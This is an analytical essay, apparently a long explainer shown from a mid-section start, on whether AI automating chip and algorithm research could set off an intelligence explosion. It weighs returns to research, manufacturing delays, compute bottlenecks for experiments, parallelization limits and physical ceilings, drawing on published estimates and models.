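These figures are based on one doubling per round, but very fast researchers might get much more done in a round of fixed length. If speed doubles after every two years of the researchers' own time and a round takes at least one calendar year, speed is 2 after two years, 4 after three, 16 after four and 4,096 after five. The following year would contain 4,096 years of research, enough for 2,048 further doublings, which no physical chip could deliver. A minimum time per round therefore keeps growth exponential only if something also limits the gain in each round. In chipmaking, the gain is probably limited because engineers can learn some things only by making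 and testing a chip.

Ord finds it quite plausible that each round improves AI by a constant factor while the time per round approaches a minimum. An intelligence explosion would then have four phases:

- **Phase 0:** people do the research, and growth is exponential.
- **Phase 1:** AI does more and more of it, the rounds get shorter, and the growth rate climbs.
- **Phase 2:** the rounds can get no shorter, and growth is exponential again, but at a much higher rate.
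- **Phase 3:** the technology approaches its limits, and growth levels off.

In the example with a three-month minimum, phase 1 lasts 3.75 years, and growth in phase 2 is 16-fold per year. An observer in phase 1 would see growth accelerating but could not tell from the curve alone when the acceleration would stop. Ord suggests that governments might require leading AI companies to report how long their rounds take.

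### Better chips and more chips

Computing power can grow through better chips or more chips. These two kinds of growth face different obstacles, but Solomonoff's equations combine them. In his model, machines get cheaper while society keeps buying them.

A better chip design raises the computing power produced by every factory that makes it, but finding one takes increasingly difficult research. Building more chips requires no discovery, but at constant prices each doubling costs as much as the whole existing stock and needs more factories, power stations and data centres. The extra chips mostly run more AI researchers in parallel, which points to a lower λ.

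Each route has its own delays. The following are approximate.

| Step | Time | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Designing a chip for an existing manufacturing process | one to three years | Google's first AI chip took 15 months from design to use in data centres |
| Making the chip | three to four months, plus packaging and testing | a wafer passes through many hundreds of steps |
| Building a factory | two to four years | TSMC began its first Arizona plant in 2021 and reached volume production in late 2024 |
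| Developing a new kind of lithography | decades | extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography went from the laboratory in the 1980s to mass production in 2019 |

Lithography uses light to print circuit patterns onto silicon. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography uses a very short wavelength to print finer patterns. Ord gives the search for its successor as an example of a feedback loop that lasts decades.

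Even if AI could design a perfect chip in an afternoon, a factory would need several months to make it. The three-month minimum in the example above favors the argument for a rapid explosion, because it leaves no time for design, packaging, testing or installation and assumes that existing factories can make every new chip.

A round takes longer than the gap between products. Nvidia releases new AI chips about once a year, with several design teams working at the same time. By the time a new chip reaches data centres, engineers have already finished much of the design of its successor, and AI running on the new chip can help only with later ones.

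These delays could become shorter. Factories take years to build partly because of permits, shortages of specialised workers and long queues for equipment. AI-controlled robots might reduce all of these, but the robots would then be part of the loop too, and someone would have to build them first. New lithography offers the largest possible saving of time, because people spent much of those decades on problems that a larger or faster research community might have solved sooner. It also carries the most risk of delay, since nobody can test a new light source, mirror or coating without making it.

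A hardware loop with very high returns to research can still take most of a decade to produce dramatic gains if each round takes two years. If each round doubled computing power and never took less than two years, progress would be no faster than Moore's law, even with returns to research of 5.

### AI in chip design

AI systems already do some chip design. In 2021, Azalia Mirhoseini, Anna Goldie and colleagues at Google described in *Nature* a system, later named AlphaChip, that arranges the large blocks of circuitry on a chip. It places one block at a time and is scored at the end on features such as short wires and little crowding. Over many attempts, it learns which arrangements score well. The team reported that in under six hours the system produced layouts that matched or beat those of human engineers, who could need months. Google has used AlphaChip for several generations of its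 own AI chips, which run Google's AI models.

Other researchers disputed the result. In 2023, Chung-Kuan Cheng, Andrew Kahng and colleagues at the University of California, San Diego, rebuilt the method and found that older optimisation techniques and commercial software usually did better. Igor Markov, a researcher at the design-software company Synopsys, argued that the *Nature* paper had left out important details and used weak comparisons. Google's researchers replied that the San Diego team had skipped pre-training, in which the system practises on other chips first, and had used far less computing power. *Nature* reviewed the paper and in 2024 let it stand with an addendum.

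Google's own use of the system is evidence that it works well enough for real chips. It is weaker evidence that the system beats the best alternatives, because outsiders cannot repeat the comparison on Google's secret designs.

The dispute has limited bearing on the hardware loop, however, because arranging blocks is only one of many steps. If that step takes eight weeks of a 100-week design project and AI reduces it to an afternoon, the project is at most 8% shorter, and manufacturing the chip takes as long as before. A better layout can also make the finished chip faster or more efficient, but Google reported reductions in wire length of only a few percent.

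Later systems work on other steps in chip design. In 2025, Google DeepMind reported that AlphaEvolve, which uses language models to write and improve programs, had found unnecessary bits to remove from an arithmetic circuit. Google planned to include the change in a future AI chip. Synopsys sells software that searches through thousands of design settings, and Nvidia has trained language models to answer its engineers' questions and write scripts for design tools.

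So far this looks much more like Yudkowsky's engineers who use computers than his researchers who run on them. People still choose what to build and decide whether the finished design is good enough. A single impressive layout is weak evidence for the loop. Stronger evidence would be that the total time from the start of one design to the start of the next was falling, or that a new manufacturing process had arrived years early because AI had done the research.

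### How far chips can improve

Ord's last phase begins when little is left to improve. Chalmers grants that physics imposes limits, but he doubts that human thinking is anywhere near them. Both speed and intelligence might therefore go far beyond human levels before the process stops.

Silicon chips could reach their limits quite early. Anson Ho, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu estimated in 2023 that the best possible chips of the present kind would be about 200 times as energy-efficient as the processors of the time, a gain of between seven and eight doublings. At 16-fold growth a year, chips would reach that limit in less than two years. Further gains would then require a different technology, which could take much longer to develop than improving the old one.

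The physicist Rolf Landauer identified a more basic limit in 1961. Erasing one bit of information at room temperature releases at least about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules of heat. Nvidia's H100 chip performs about 10¹⁵ simple calculations a second at 700 watts, so each calculation uses enough energy to erase about 240 million bits at Landauer's limit. An ideal chip that had to erase 1,000 bits per calculation could be about 240,000 times as efficient as the H100. If efficiency grew 16-fold a year, chips would reach that level in about four and a half years. Computers that avoid erasing information could in principle do better, though nobody has built a practical one for AI.

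These limits apply to computation per unit of energy, so total computing power could continue to rise as long as people built more chips and power plants. That growth also has an eventual limit because, as Ord points out, the solar system has only one star and expansion beyond it would be slow. Long before then, better designs would no longer add much, so the hardware loop would depend mainly on how quickly factories and power plants could multiply.

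## Better algorithms on a fixed stock of chips

The software loop avoids most of the delays in chipmaking, but it can sustain an explosion only if algorithms keep improving fast enough once computing power stops growing.

### Two runs of the loop

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, explains the loop with a toy example. One AI researcher writes one paper a month, and two papers double the efficiency of AI software. After two months, the same chips can run two researchers. If the next doubling takes six papers, the two researchers need three months. If the one after that takes 18, four researchers need four and a half months. Progress slows even though the workforce keeps doubling.

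Suppose instead that each doubling requires 1.5 times as many papers as the last. The doublings then take 2 months, 1.5 months, about 1.1 months and so on, and the infinite series adds up to eight months. Progress speeds up whenever each doubling requires less than twice as many papers as the last.

The research equation gives the same dividing line. With L = C · A and the chips fixed, doubling A multiplies the effort term by 2^λ and the difficulty term by 2^β. Each doubling therefore takes

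2^β / 2^λ = 2^(β−λ)

times as long as the one before. This is less than 1 when r is above 1.

The equation also shows why r counts doublings. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, integrate it between two dates:

A(t₂)^β − A(t₁)^β = β · δ · ∫ L^λ dt

If λ is 1, the integral is the total research effort between those dates. Once A is far above its starting level, doubling the total effort to date doubles A^β, so A doubles r = 1/β times. If λ is below 1 and the workforce grows exponentially, A eventually grows r times as fast as the workforce.

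In the table below, the first doubling takes one month. Forethought roughly estimates that a doubling would take a month or two once AI can do all the research, compared with about six months in early 2025. The two rows with λ = 1 follow Forethought's examples, and the other two show what happens if extra researchers partly duplicate one another's work.

| r | λ | First five doublings (days) | Result in the model |
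|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 30, 19, 12, 8, 5 | infinite after 2.7 months |
| 3 | 0.5 | 30, 24, 19, 15, 12 | infinite after 4.8 months |
| 0.7 | 1 | 30, 41, 55, 74, 100 | 46-fold gain after a year |
| 0.7 | 0.5 | 30, 35, 41, 48, 55 | 150-fold gain after a year |

A lower λ brings both outcomes closer to steady exponential growth. It delays the explosion when r (λ/β) is 3 and makes progress fade more slowly when r is 0.7. Ord instead uses r for the whole exponent, 1+λ−β, which reflects this difference. That exponent is 1.67 in the first row and 1.33 in the second, although λ/β is 3 in both.

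Even in the third row, progress would be very fast in the first year. Efficiency would rise 46-fold, or about 5.5 doublings, while chips and algorithms together have recently delivered about 3.8 doublings a year. But in the second year, efficiency would rise only fourfold.

The one-month start could be too optimistic. The first AI systems to match human experts might have to think for thousands of seconds to do what an expert does in one. Forethought notes that in that case, even ten million systems would do the work of only a few thousand experts, and progress would speed up less at first.

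### Estimates of r

Researchers can estimate r from past human research by dividing the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. For algorithms in general, Forethought uses a typical improvement of 28% a year on problems with large datasets. US programming jobs and computer science degrees, as a proxy for research effort, grew by about 7% a year between 1970 and 2014, so r is about 4. This estimate is very rough because few of those programmers and graduates were trying to improve these algorithms.

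Erdil and colleagues used statistical models that allow for random variation and sudden jumps. One case is Stockfish, a free chess program that volunteers have improved continually since 2013. They converted its rating gains into efficiency, counting about 99 rating points as one doubling, and then estimated the λ and β that best fit its history up to 2024, including a large jump in 2020 when Stockfish adopted neural networks. For fields with few data points, they started from broad assumptions about the exponents and updated them on the evidence.

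| Field | Central estimate of r |
|---|---|
| Programs that solve logical formulas (Boolean satisfiability) | 3.5 |
| Reinforcement learning (data needed for training) | 1.6 |
| Computer vision (computation needed for training) | 1.4 |
| Linear programming, a standard optimisation method | 1.1 |
| Chess | 0.8 |
| Productivity of the whole US economy | 0.25 |

Computer vision is the closest of these to the AI systems that would drive an explosion. Its 90% range runs from 0.8 to 2.4, which includes both a clear slowdown and a rapid acceleration. Forethought also cites preliminary internal work at Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, which suggested that r for language models was at least as high.

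Erdil and colleagues found a deeper weakness in the method using data on the US economy. The number of researchers and the level of productivity both rose so steadily that their correlation was 0.974. As a result, 67 years of data held about as much information about λ and β separately as three independent years would. The data could not rule out a λ of zero, at which extra researchers would contribute nothing. That value is implausible, but the software loop depends on λ, and these data provide almost no information about its size.

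Another difficulty is that most of the AI estimates are for the efficiency of training a model, while L = C · A depends on the efficiency of running one, which determines how many AI researchers the chips can run. The two have often improved together, and developers can use gains in training efficiency to build more capable models, but an estimate for one does not automatically apply to the other.

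Forethought adjusts the estimates for what they leave out. Improvements made after the main training run, such as fine-tuning and better prompts, multiply the gains from better training and might double r. New capabilities, which efficiency figures largely exclude, might double it again. This gives a best guess of 1 to 4. Forethought then halves the range to between 0.5 and 2, because some of the historical gains may have depended on the growth in computing power over the same period.

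These adjustments are educated guesses, and they are large enough to change the outcome. On a logarithmic scale, the midpoint of the final range is exactly 1, the threshold between acceleration and a slowdown. The range therefore gives no clear reason to expect acceleration, although Forethought considers an explosion "at least decently likely" if nobody prevents it.

### Why research effort is hard to measure

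The value of r also depends on which researchers are counted. If efficiency doubles every nine months and the number of people publishing in the field doubles every two years, r is about 2.7. If the count includes only people at the leading laboratories, and their number doubles every six months, r is about 0.67. The same rate of progress can therefore imply an explosion or a slowdown, depending on who is counted. Erdil and colleagues warn that the difference is largest in new fields, where a narrow group grows quickly from a small base.

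A count of researchers leaves out some research inputs. If larger computers helped researchers find better algorithms, attributing all the progress to the researchers makes the estimate of r too high. Ignoring ideas from neighbouring fields causes the same error. AI systems also now write much of the code at leading developers, so a count of people misses a growing share of the effort. Spending is an imperfect measure too, because a sudden increase in funding can raise salaries without adding much research, and new recruits may be less productive than existing staff.

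In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025), Ho and Whitfill argue that the data and assumptions behind the debate are "shakier than most people realize". They think experiments are now the best way to improve the evidence. Ho also worked on the 2024 survey of estimation methods.

A developer could, for example, give similar research teams the same chips but different numbers of AI researchers. The results would provide direct evidence about λ, which can barely be separated from β using historical records. Measuring β would take longer, because the teams would have to work through several doublings to show how quickly the research gets harder.

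### How fast algorithms are improving

Estimates of algorithmic progress vary widely. The table's figure for GPT-2, a 2019 language model, comes from Cunningham and colleagues, who report that the training time needed to match it fell 700-fold between 2019 and 2026. Forethought collected the other doubling times.

| Measure | Doubling time | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|
| Training image-recognition systems, 2012–2019 | 16 months | 1.7-fold |
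| Training to the level of GPT-2, 2019–2026 | 9 months | 2.5-fold |
| Training language models, 2012–2023 | 8 months (range 5–14) | 2.8-fold (1.8–5.3) |
| Training systems to play Go | 4 months | 8-fold |
| Price of running language models, from late 2021 | 3.6 months | 10-fold |
| Training systems to play the video game Dota | 25 days | about 25,000-fold |

The Dota figure is so high because it covers a short period soon after researchers first tackled the game, when there was a lot of waste to remove. The price figure also includes cheaper chips and lower profit margins. But measuring the cost of matching an old model understates progress, because it ignores the new things that later models can do. It also leaves out techniques applied after training, which have often individually been worth more than a fivefold increase in training computation, at least on particular tasks. Forethought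 chose a doubling time of six months, or a fourfold gain each year, as a compromise between the training and price estimates.

The estimates also differ because an algorithm can save much more computation in a large training run than in a small one. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Hans Gundlach and colleagues examined an earlier estimate that algorithms had made training 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. By removing important innovations from small models one at a time, they accounted for less than a tenfold gain, and adding other innovations from the literature brought the total to less than 100-fold. Most of the remaining gain came from the switch to the Transformer, the network design behind current language models. Its advantage over the previous design grows with the size of the training run.

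A gain of 100-fold over 11 years is about 1.5-fold a year, while 22,000-fold is about 2.5-fold a year. Progress has therefore been much slower for small models than for the largest ones.

This matters for the software loop because growth in computation can be mistaken for better algorithms. Suppose a new design's advantage over the old one increases tenfold for every 1,000-fold increase in the size of training runs. If runs grow 4.5-fold a year, the measured advantage rises by 65% a year even if nobody discovers a better algorithm. If total measured progress is 2.8-fold a year, larger runs account for nearly half of the doublings. With the chips fixed, that part of the progress would stop, and an r of 1.4 would fall to about 0.7.

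A developer would keep the advantages it had already gained at its existing scale, which is very large for a company with millions of chips. But new ideas would have to come from experiments that fit on those chips. This could be a problem, because *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025) reports that the improvements that help most at large scale also take the most computation to find and check. How far AI researchers could work around a shortage of computation for experiments is a separate question.

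### When the easy gains run out

The difficulty exponent already accounts for a common objection to the argument, that researchers find the easy improvements first. An r of 1.4 means that progress could accelerate even though each improvement is harder to find than the last. The objection therefore succeeds only if difficulty starts to rise faster than it did in the past, which would lower r.

Lu, Bao and colleagues (2026) provide some evidence for this in *Stronger artificial intelligence breakthroughs hasten their own exhaustion*. They analysed 7.2 million computer science papers from 1990 to 2025 and treated each recurring noun as an idea. An idea is active while at least ten papers a year use it, and dead after three years below that level. The number of active ideas rose after AlexNet, an image-recognition system from 2012, and then dipped modestly. It rose to a higher level after the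 Transformer appeared in 2017 and then fell much more sharply. It has begun to bend downward again since large language models arrived, although Lu, Bao and colleagues say this latest period is too short for a definite conclusion.

Lu and colleagues think breakthroughs attract so much attention that they use up the variety of ideas the next breakthrough would come from. In their data, more than half of researchers' moves between subfields were into AI, and attention became more concentrated on a few keywords after 2017.

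The study measures vocabulary in published papers, but leading AI companies keep many of their methods secret. The training time needed to match GPT-2 fell 700-fold over much of the same period, so a decline in active ideas evidently did not stop efficiency gains. Each breakthrough also raised the number of ideas the field could support. The study is therefore better evidence that a single approach runs out of new ideas than that progress as a whole will stop.

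If the explanation is right, though, λ could fall when AIs do the research, because millions of copies of one model could share the same tastes and pursue the same few ideas. A developer could respond by assigning the copies different research directions, which is much harder to do with millions of human scientists.

### How high the ceiling is

Algorithms cannot improve forever on fixed chips, so r must eventually fall to zero. How much this matters depends on how far away the limit is. Suppose that r starts at 2, λ stays at 1 and the first doubling takes 30 days. Suppose also that the limit is 20 doublings away, a gain of about a millionfold, and that r falls by 0.1 with each doubling.

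The doublings get shorter until the tenth, which takes about four days. By then, 116 days have passed and software is about 1,000 times as efficient. The sixteenth doubling finishes within six months of the start, bringing the gain to about 65,000 times. The ceiling eventually ends the explosion, with the eighteenth doubling alone taking 11 months.

If the ceiling is only five doublings away and r falls by 0.4 with each doubling, the first four doublings take 98 days, and little further improvement is possible. Four doublings are roughly a year of progress at the recent combined pace of chips and algorithms, so the jump would be sudden but much smaller.

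Forethought sees no reason to think the ceiling on what better algorithms can achieve is only slightly above human level, since people are probably simply the first animals clever enough to do science. It also expects the first AI systems that can automate AI research to take far more computation to train than a human brain uses while growing up, which suggests that algorithms could improve a lot.

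A calculation with a large margin of error supports this. In 2020, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith estimated that 10¹⁵ operations a second would probably be enough to match the brain. Over about 30 years, or a billion seconds, that is 10²⁴ operations. The largest training runs of 2025 used more than 10²⁶, so learning as efficiently as a brain would reduce the computation needed at least a hundredfold, or by nearly seven halvings. But Carlsmith's main range ran from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ operations a second, and at the top of that range the gap disappears. The calculation also leaves out whatever evolution built into the brain before birth.

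### Training each new model

The loop could also be slower than the equation implies because developers usually have to train a new model from scratch to benefit fully from a better training method, and the main training run can take months. In the example with r = 3 and λ = 1, the tenth doubling takes less than 12 hours, which is shorter than any present-day training run.

Some improvements avoid the delay of a full training run. Better prompts and scaffolding (software that lets a model use tools or work in several steps) need no retraining, and fine-tuning takes much less time than the main run. Research also continues while a model trains, so some gains would arrive later and in larger steps instead of being lost. It is unclear whether prompting, scaffolding and fine-tuning could sustain progress through many doublings.

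Developers could also use part of each efficiency gain to shorten the next run. Forethought gives the example of a two-month run followed by a 30-fold gain in training efficiency. The developer could make the next run a third as long and still do the equivalent of ten times as much training. If this happened after every run, successive runs would last about 60, 20, 7 and 2 days, and all the later runs together would take about one more day.

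Forethought says that this works as long as each run is somewhat faster than the last, but by Ord's theorem that is not enough. For example, runs of 60, 30, 20, 15 days and so on keep getting shorter, but their total length grows without limit.

Shortening training runs also uses up some of the progress in algorithms, about a third of the doublings in the 30-fold example. A run that is a third as long on the same chips uses a third of the raw computation, so algorithms that work best at large scale would lose some of their advantage. If developers test each model before they let it do research, the tests also set a minimum time per round. Retraining therefore need not stop rapid growth, but it makes the later, fastest part of the curve much less plausible.

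### How fast and how far

Davidson and Tom Houlden put these considerations together in a simulation, *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025). They assume that AI can do all AI research and that the stock of chips stays fixed. They then vary three quantities:

- The initial speed-up in software progress, with a median of eightfold.
- The value of r after that speed-up, from 0.4 to 3.6 with a median of 1.2.
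- The distance to the ceiling, with r falling as software gets closer to it.

They estimate about a 60% chance of more than three years of AI progress in less than one year, and about a 20% chance of more than ten. A year of progress means the amount that chips and software combined have recently produced in a year.

The first result depends heavily on the initial speed-up. If algorithms have recently supplied 1.6 of a total of 3.8 doublings a year, making algorithmic progress eight times as fast gives 12.8 doublings a year. At the recent total rate, that is 3.4 years of progress in one year, even if r is exactly 1 and progress doesn't accelerate further. Someone who doubts that AI researchers would immediately make software progress eight times as fast should therefore give a lower probability, whatever they think about r.

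The second result depends much more on the ceiling. By the same estimates, ten years of progress is 38 doublings, which would make software about 270 billion times as efficient on the same chips. At a constant r of 1.2 and a λ of 1, the loop would complete those doublings in under nine months, so the main question is whether software can improve that much.

The evidence on that point is thin. The simulation's estimate of the ceiling relies on interviews in which people guessed how much more efficient than the brain software could become. Replying to a reader, one of its two authors accepted the criticism that the true uncertainty is much wider than the range they used, and that a wider range would make the most dramatic explosions more likely. A wider range would also raise the chance of a ceiling so low that the loop stalls within months.

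## Inputs that more machine thinking cannot replace

The software loop increases the amount of thinking that goes into AI research, but the research also needs experiments, which run on chips. If the number of chips is fixed and more thinking cannot replace experiments, millions of AI researchers could spend most of their time waiting to use the same computers.

### Thinking and experiments

Suppose a developer has 100 times as much thinking but can run no more experiments than before. How much faster its research goes depends on the elasticity of substitution (σ, sigma), which measures how easily one input can replace another. Economists define it by how the mix of inputs changes with their relative prices. If researchers become 10% more expensive relative to computation, a company will use about 20% more computation per researcher if its σ is 2, but only about 5% more if its σ is 0.5.

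A standard formula converts σ into research output:

output = [w · E^ρ + (1−w) · L^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ−1)/σ

E is the number of experiments and L is the amount of thinking, and both start at 1. The weight w is the share of research spending that goes on experiments at the start, assuming the company spends its money efficiently. When σ is exactly 1, the formula becomes E^w · L^(1−w). With equal weights, it gives these results:

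| σ | Output with 100 times the thinking | Output with unlimited thinking |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 30 times | unlimited |
| 1 | 10 times | unlimited |
| 0.5 | 1.98 times | 2 times |
| 0 | unchanged | unchanged |

At a σ of 0.5, ten times the thinking raises output 1.8-fold, and any further increase in thinking can add at most another 10%. Any σ below 1 produces a ceiling like this, and its height also depends on the weights. At a σ of 0.5, the ceiling is 10-fold if experiments take a tenth of the budget, but only 1.5-fold if they take two-thirds. AI companies are probably closer to two-thirds, since Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' salaries made up only about a third of the cost of training models.

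In the middle case, where σ is 1, more thinking always raises output, but the returns to research (r) must be higher to produce an explosion. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* uses this case for technology in general and gives thinking a weight of 0.7, because labour accounts for about 70% of research spending. A hundredfold increase in thinking then raises output 25-fold, and r must exceed 1/0.7, or about 1.4, instead of 1. If thinking has a weight of a third, the same increase raises output less than fivefold and r must exceed 3.

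### What the spending of AI companies shows

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate σ for AI research. They show that if σ is below 1, a software-only explosion requires a negative difficulty exponent, which means improvements get easier to find as technology advances. They consider this fairly implausible because it would allow even a fixed team of human researchers to set off an explosion.

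Their data cover OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, with 27 observations, each of one company in one year. Computation became much cheaper relative to wages over this period, so they could measure how far the companies shifted towards it. In their basic model, σ is the slope of a line relating research computation per employee to the ratio of wages to the price of computation, with both quantities on logarithmic scales.

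The data are rough. The staff numbers do not separate researchers from other employees, and many of the wages come from job advertisements and salary websites. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research computation, so they relied on a press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on it as on training in 2024, and applied that ratio to every company and year.

They estimated σ in two ways. One estimate uses raw computation as the input researchers need, and the other uses the number of experiments near the size of the largest models, which is research computation divided by training computation. If the largest models become ten times as big, the same chips can run only a tenth as many of these experiments.

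| Data used | σ for raw computation | σ for near-frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| All 27 observations | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| 2020 onwards | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Different method for computing prices | 0.89 | −0.13 |

The model does not allow a negative σ, but the estimate of −0.10 is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra thinking adds nothing unless the number of experiments also rises. Records from the same companies therefore suggest both that thinking can easily replace computation and that it cannot replace large experiments at all.

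Price changes explain how both results are possible. Wages fell as a share of spending even though computation was getting cheaper, so companies must have bought much more computation, as they would if it could replace labour. But the largest models grew so fast that the price of one near-frontier experiment rose faster than wages. Companies spent a growing share of their money on these experiments even as they became more expensive, which suggests that they couldn't do without them.

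The second model has some support. If raw computation were the right input, accounting for the size of training runs should barely change the estimate of σ, but doing so lowers it from 2.58 to −0.10. However, applying the same one-third ratio everywhere makes the number of near-frontier experiments constant by assumption. Whitfill and Wu warn that this estimate could be badly wrong if the true ratio changed over time. Cunningham and colleagues cite another estimate, that in 2024 OpenAI used 90% of its research and development computation for experiments and 10% for final training runs. If the assumed ratio was wrong by the same factor every year, σ would be unchanged, but nobody outside the companies knows whether the error was constant.

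The result for raw computation is not entirely secure either. Whitfill and Wu describe their checks as qualitatively similar, but the σ of 0.89 in the table is below the threshold of 1. This makes little practical difference, because with equal weights it puts the ceiling at roughly 300-fold.

Cunningham and colleagues, including Whitfill and Wu, call these findings inconclusive. The most important unknown is whether researchers must test new ideas at close to full size. Companies could find out by randomly giving teams different amounts of labour and computation, though this would be expensive. A cheaper way is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computation, or both.

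### Smaller and better-chosen experiments

If tests at a thousandth of full size reliably predicted full-size results, a developer could run 1,000 experiments with the compute needed for one full-size test. This would make research much faster, but Whitfill and Wu show that a fixed advantage like this does not change the conditions for an explosion. For acceleration to continue, AI researchers would have to keep learning more from ever smaller tests. This reply therefore depends on small experiments being informative about large models, which is doubtful for improvements that only help at large scale.

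AI researchers could also choose their experiments better than people do. This reply assumes that AI can predict more accurately than the best human researchers which experiments will work. Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* argues that when computation is scarce, there is no point in running copies of an AI researcher whose ideas are no better than those of the best human. This overstates the case, because the copies could still write code and find mistakes that waste computation.

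The gains from better prediction are also limited. If one in ten of a human team's experiments succeeds, perfectly predicting which ones will succeed would make the team at most ten times as productive. Further gains would have to come from new ideas that are worth more when they succeed.

A shortage of chips for experiments is one of the main reasons to doubt that a software-only explosion is possible, yet Forethought writes that hardware constraints are irrelevant if such an explosion is possible.

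### Steps that must follow one another

More researchers cannot always finish a project sooner, even with unlimited chips. Suppose a project takes one researcher 100 days. Many researchers could share 80 days of the work, but the other 20 days are spent on steps that each depend on the result of the previous one. Ten researchers would need 28 days, a hundred would need just under 21, and a million would still need 20.

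The research equation has no such limit. With a duplication exponent of 0.5, extra researchers are less useful, but a million times as many still produce progress 1,000 times as fast. Trammell (2026) considers this implausible in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, an analysis for Epoch AI. For example, he argues that no number of today's engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to find, install and test improvements, probably several times over.

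Trammell does not think the limit is permanent. An accurate simulator of the factory would let engineers test many changes at once. He calls such tools parallelization technology, a category that also includes software for coordinating teams of AI agents. In his model, either the available research effort or the technology for using it all at once determines the pace of progress, whichever is scarcer.

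The table shows what this means for the software loop if r is 1.4, λ is 1 and the first doubling of efficiency takes one month. Each doubling then requires 1.64 times as much research as the last, while the number of AI researchers doubles.

| Growth in the number of researchers who can usefully work at once, per doubling of efficiency | Length of each doubling compared with the one before | Result in the model |
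|---|---|---|
| 2 times or more | 0.82 times | infinite after 5.6 months |
| 1.8 times | 0.91 times | infinite after about 11 months |
| 1.64 times | the same | exponential growth |

These correspond to Trammell's three cases. The usual prediction holds if parallelization technology keeps up with the number of researchers. If it falls slightly behind, the explosion is slower, and if it falls further behind, automation may raise the growth rate once without making it accelerate indefinitely.

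This changes what we can infer from past growth. If AI algorithms improved more slowly than research effort grew, Trammell's model, like the standard one, predicts no explosion with fixed inputs. But if they improved faster, as an r above 1 implies, an explosion doesn't necessarily follow in his model. He thinks a shortage of researchers usually held back progress in the past, while the tools for dividing up work improved quickly enough. If so, we could learn little from historical data about a limit that might matter only when there are millions of AI researchers.

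Trammell still thinks automated research will probably produce a technological explosion. Automated researchers may be much easier to coordinate than people, since a new copy can start with everything the others know. He expects this to allow a large but limited one-time increase in how many can work together. He suggests measuring the limit by giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same research problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently, and comparing their progress over a fixed period.

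Running copies faster could shorten sequential steps that adding more copies cannot. In the 100-day project, if all the work is thinking and each researcher thinks ten times as fast, the 20 days of sequential steps take only two. But if the researchers spend 15 of those 20 days waiting for training runs, the project still takes at least 15.5 days. The reply therefore depends on the sequential steps consisting mostly of thinking. More chips let a developer run more experiments side by side, but, as Trammell points out, shortening each experiment takes advances such as faster chips. Without such advances, each round takes at least as long as its experiments.

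More intelligent copies might also need fewer steps. Trammell notes that AI systems could develop better research judgement much faster than people do. A researcher who learns from one failed test what others learn from five has four fewer tests to run.

### Data, training and physical tests

A better algorithm may be of little use without good data. Cunningham and colleagues cite conflicting views on how much a shortage of data would limit progress. One view is that most progress attributed to algorithms really comes from better data, so progress could stall when developers run out of it. Another is that most algorithmic progress helps models learn more from the same data, which would make a shortage unlikely.

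AI could relieve a data shortage by producing more data. Cunningham and colleagues think that removing poor text from the main training run probably gives only a one-time boost. But data for later training could be easier to expand, because AI could help design practice tasks that models learn from by trial and error. This should work best where a program can check the answer, as in mathematics and coding. Useful examples of research judgement will accumulate much more slowly, because it may take months to learn whether a decision was good.

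Training computation limits progress separately from computation for experiments. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with a deliberately extreme model, in which capability equals the smaller of algorithm quality (A) and training computation (T), multiplied by T. If T is fixed at 10, improving A from 5 to 10 doubles capability from 50 to 100, but improving it from 10 to 1,000 does nothing. Researchers could make discoveries that no existing computer is large enough to exploit. Either more chips or algorithms designed for training runs of the present size would remove this limit, but more chips would bring back the constraints of money and power that the software loop is supposed to avoid.

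Tests in the physical world matter less for software than for chips, robots and medicine. *Roadmap to a Roadmap* (2020), a paper on how to recognise when a crash programme could build general AI, notes that if one part of a project needs lengthy real-time training in the physical world, that part limits the speed of the whole project. Simulations could replace some tests, and more laboratories or robots could run others in parallel.

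*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that a fixed lag of a few years between research and results would delay, but not prevent, a century's worth of progress in a decade. This assumes that researchers can keep working productively while they wait. Ten three-year trials take three years if they can all run at the same time, but 30 if each depends on the result of the one before.

### The weakest link

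Even if AI could do nearly every research task, the tasks left to people might hold back progress. Charles Jones, who introduced the research equation, makes this argument for the economy as a whole in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026). Computers can do a routine calculation such as inverting a matrix almost instantly, but people still have to decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test. Jones concludes that growth cannot accelerate until machines have taken over the vast majority of the tasks that hold it back.

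His standard example is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke apart in 1986 after a rubber seal failed, however well its other parts worked. He also points out, in a passage quoted by *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), that an ordinary desktop computer is roughly 100 million times as powerful as the best computers of the early 1970s, but its users are nowhere near that much more productive.

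The formula for thinking and experiments gives the same result. If a task takes 2% of spending and σ is 0.5, an unlimited amount of that task raises total output by only about 2%.

Jones and Tonetti built a model in which machines gradually automate the production of both goods and ideas. Growth accelerates in the model, but the acceleration is "remarkably slow" because people improve slowly at the tasks they still do. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) cites their estimate that output would be 4% higher by 2040, with a growth explosion perhaps detectable some time after 2100. *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) reports that in their fastest scenario, based on the pace of Moore's law, economic growth reaches 13% by 2040. The post itself expects at least 30% by then, mainly because it expects automation to come much earlier.

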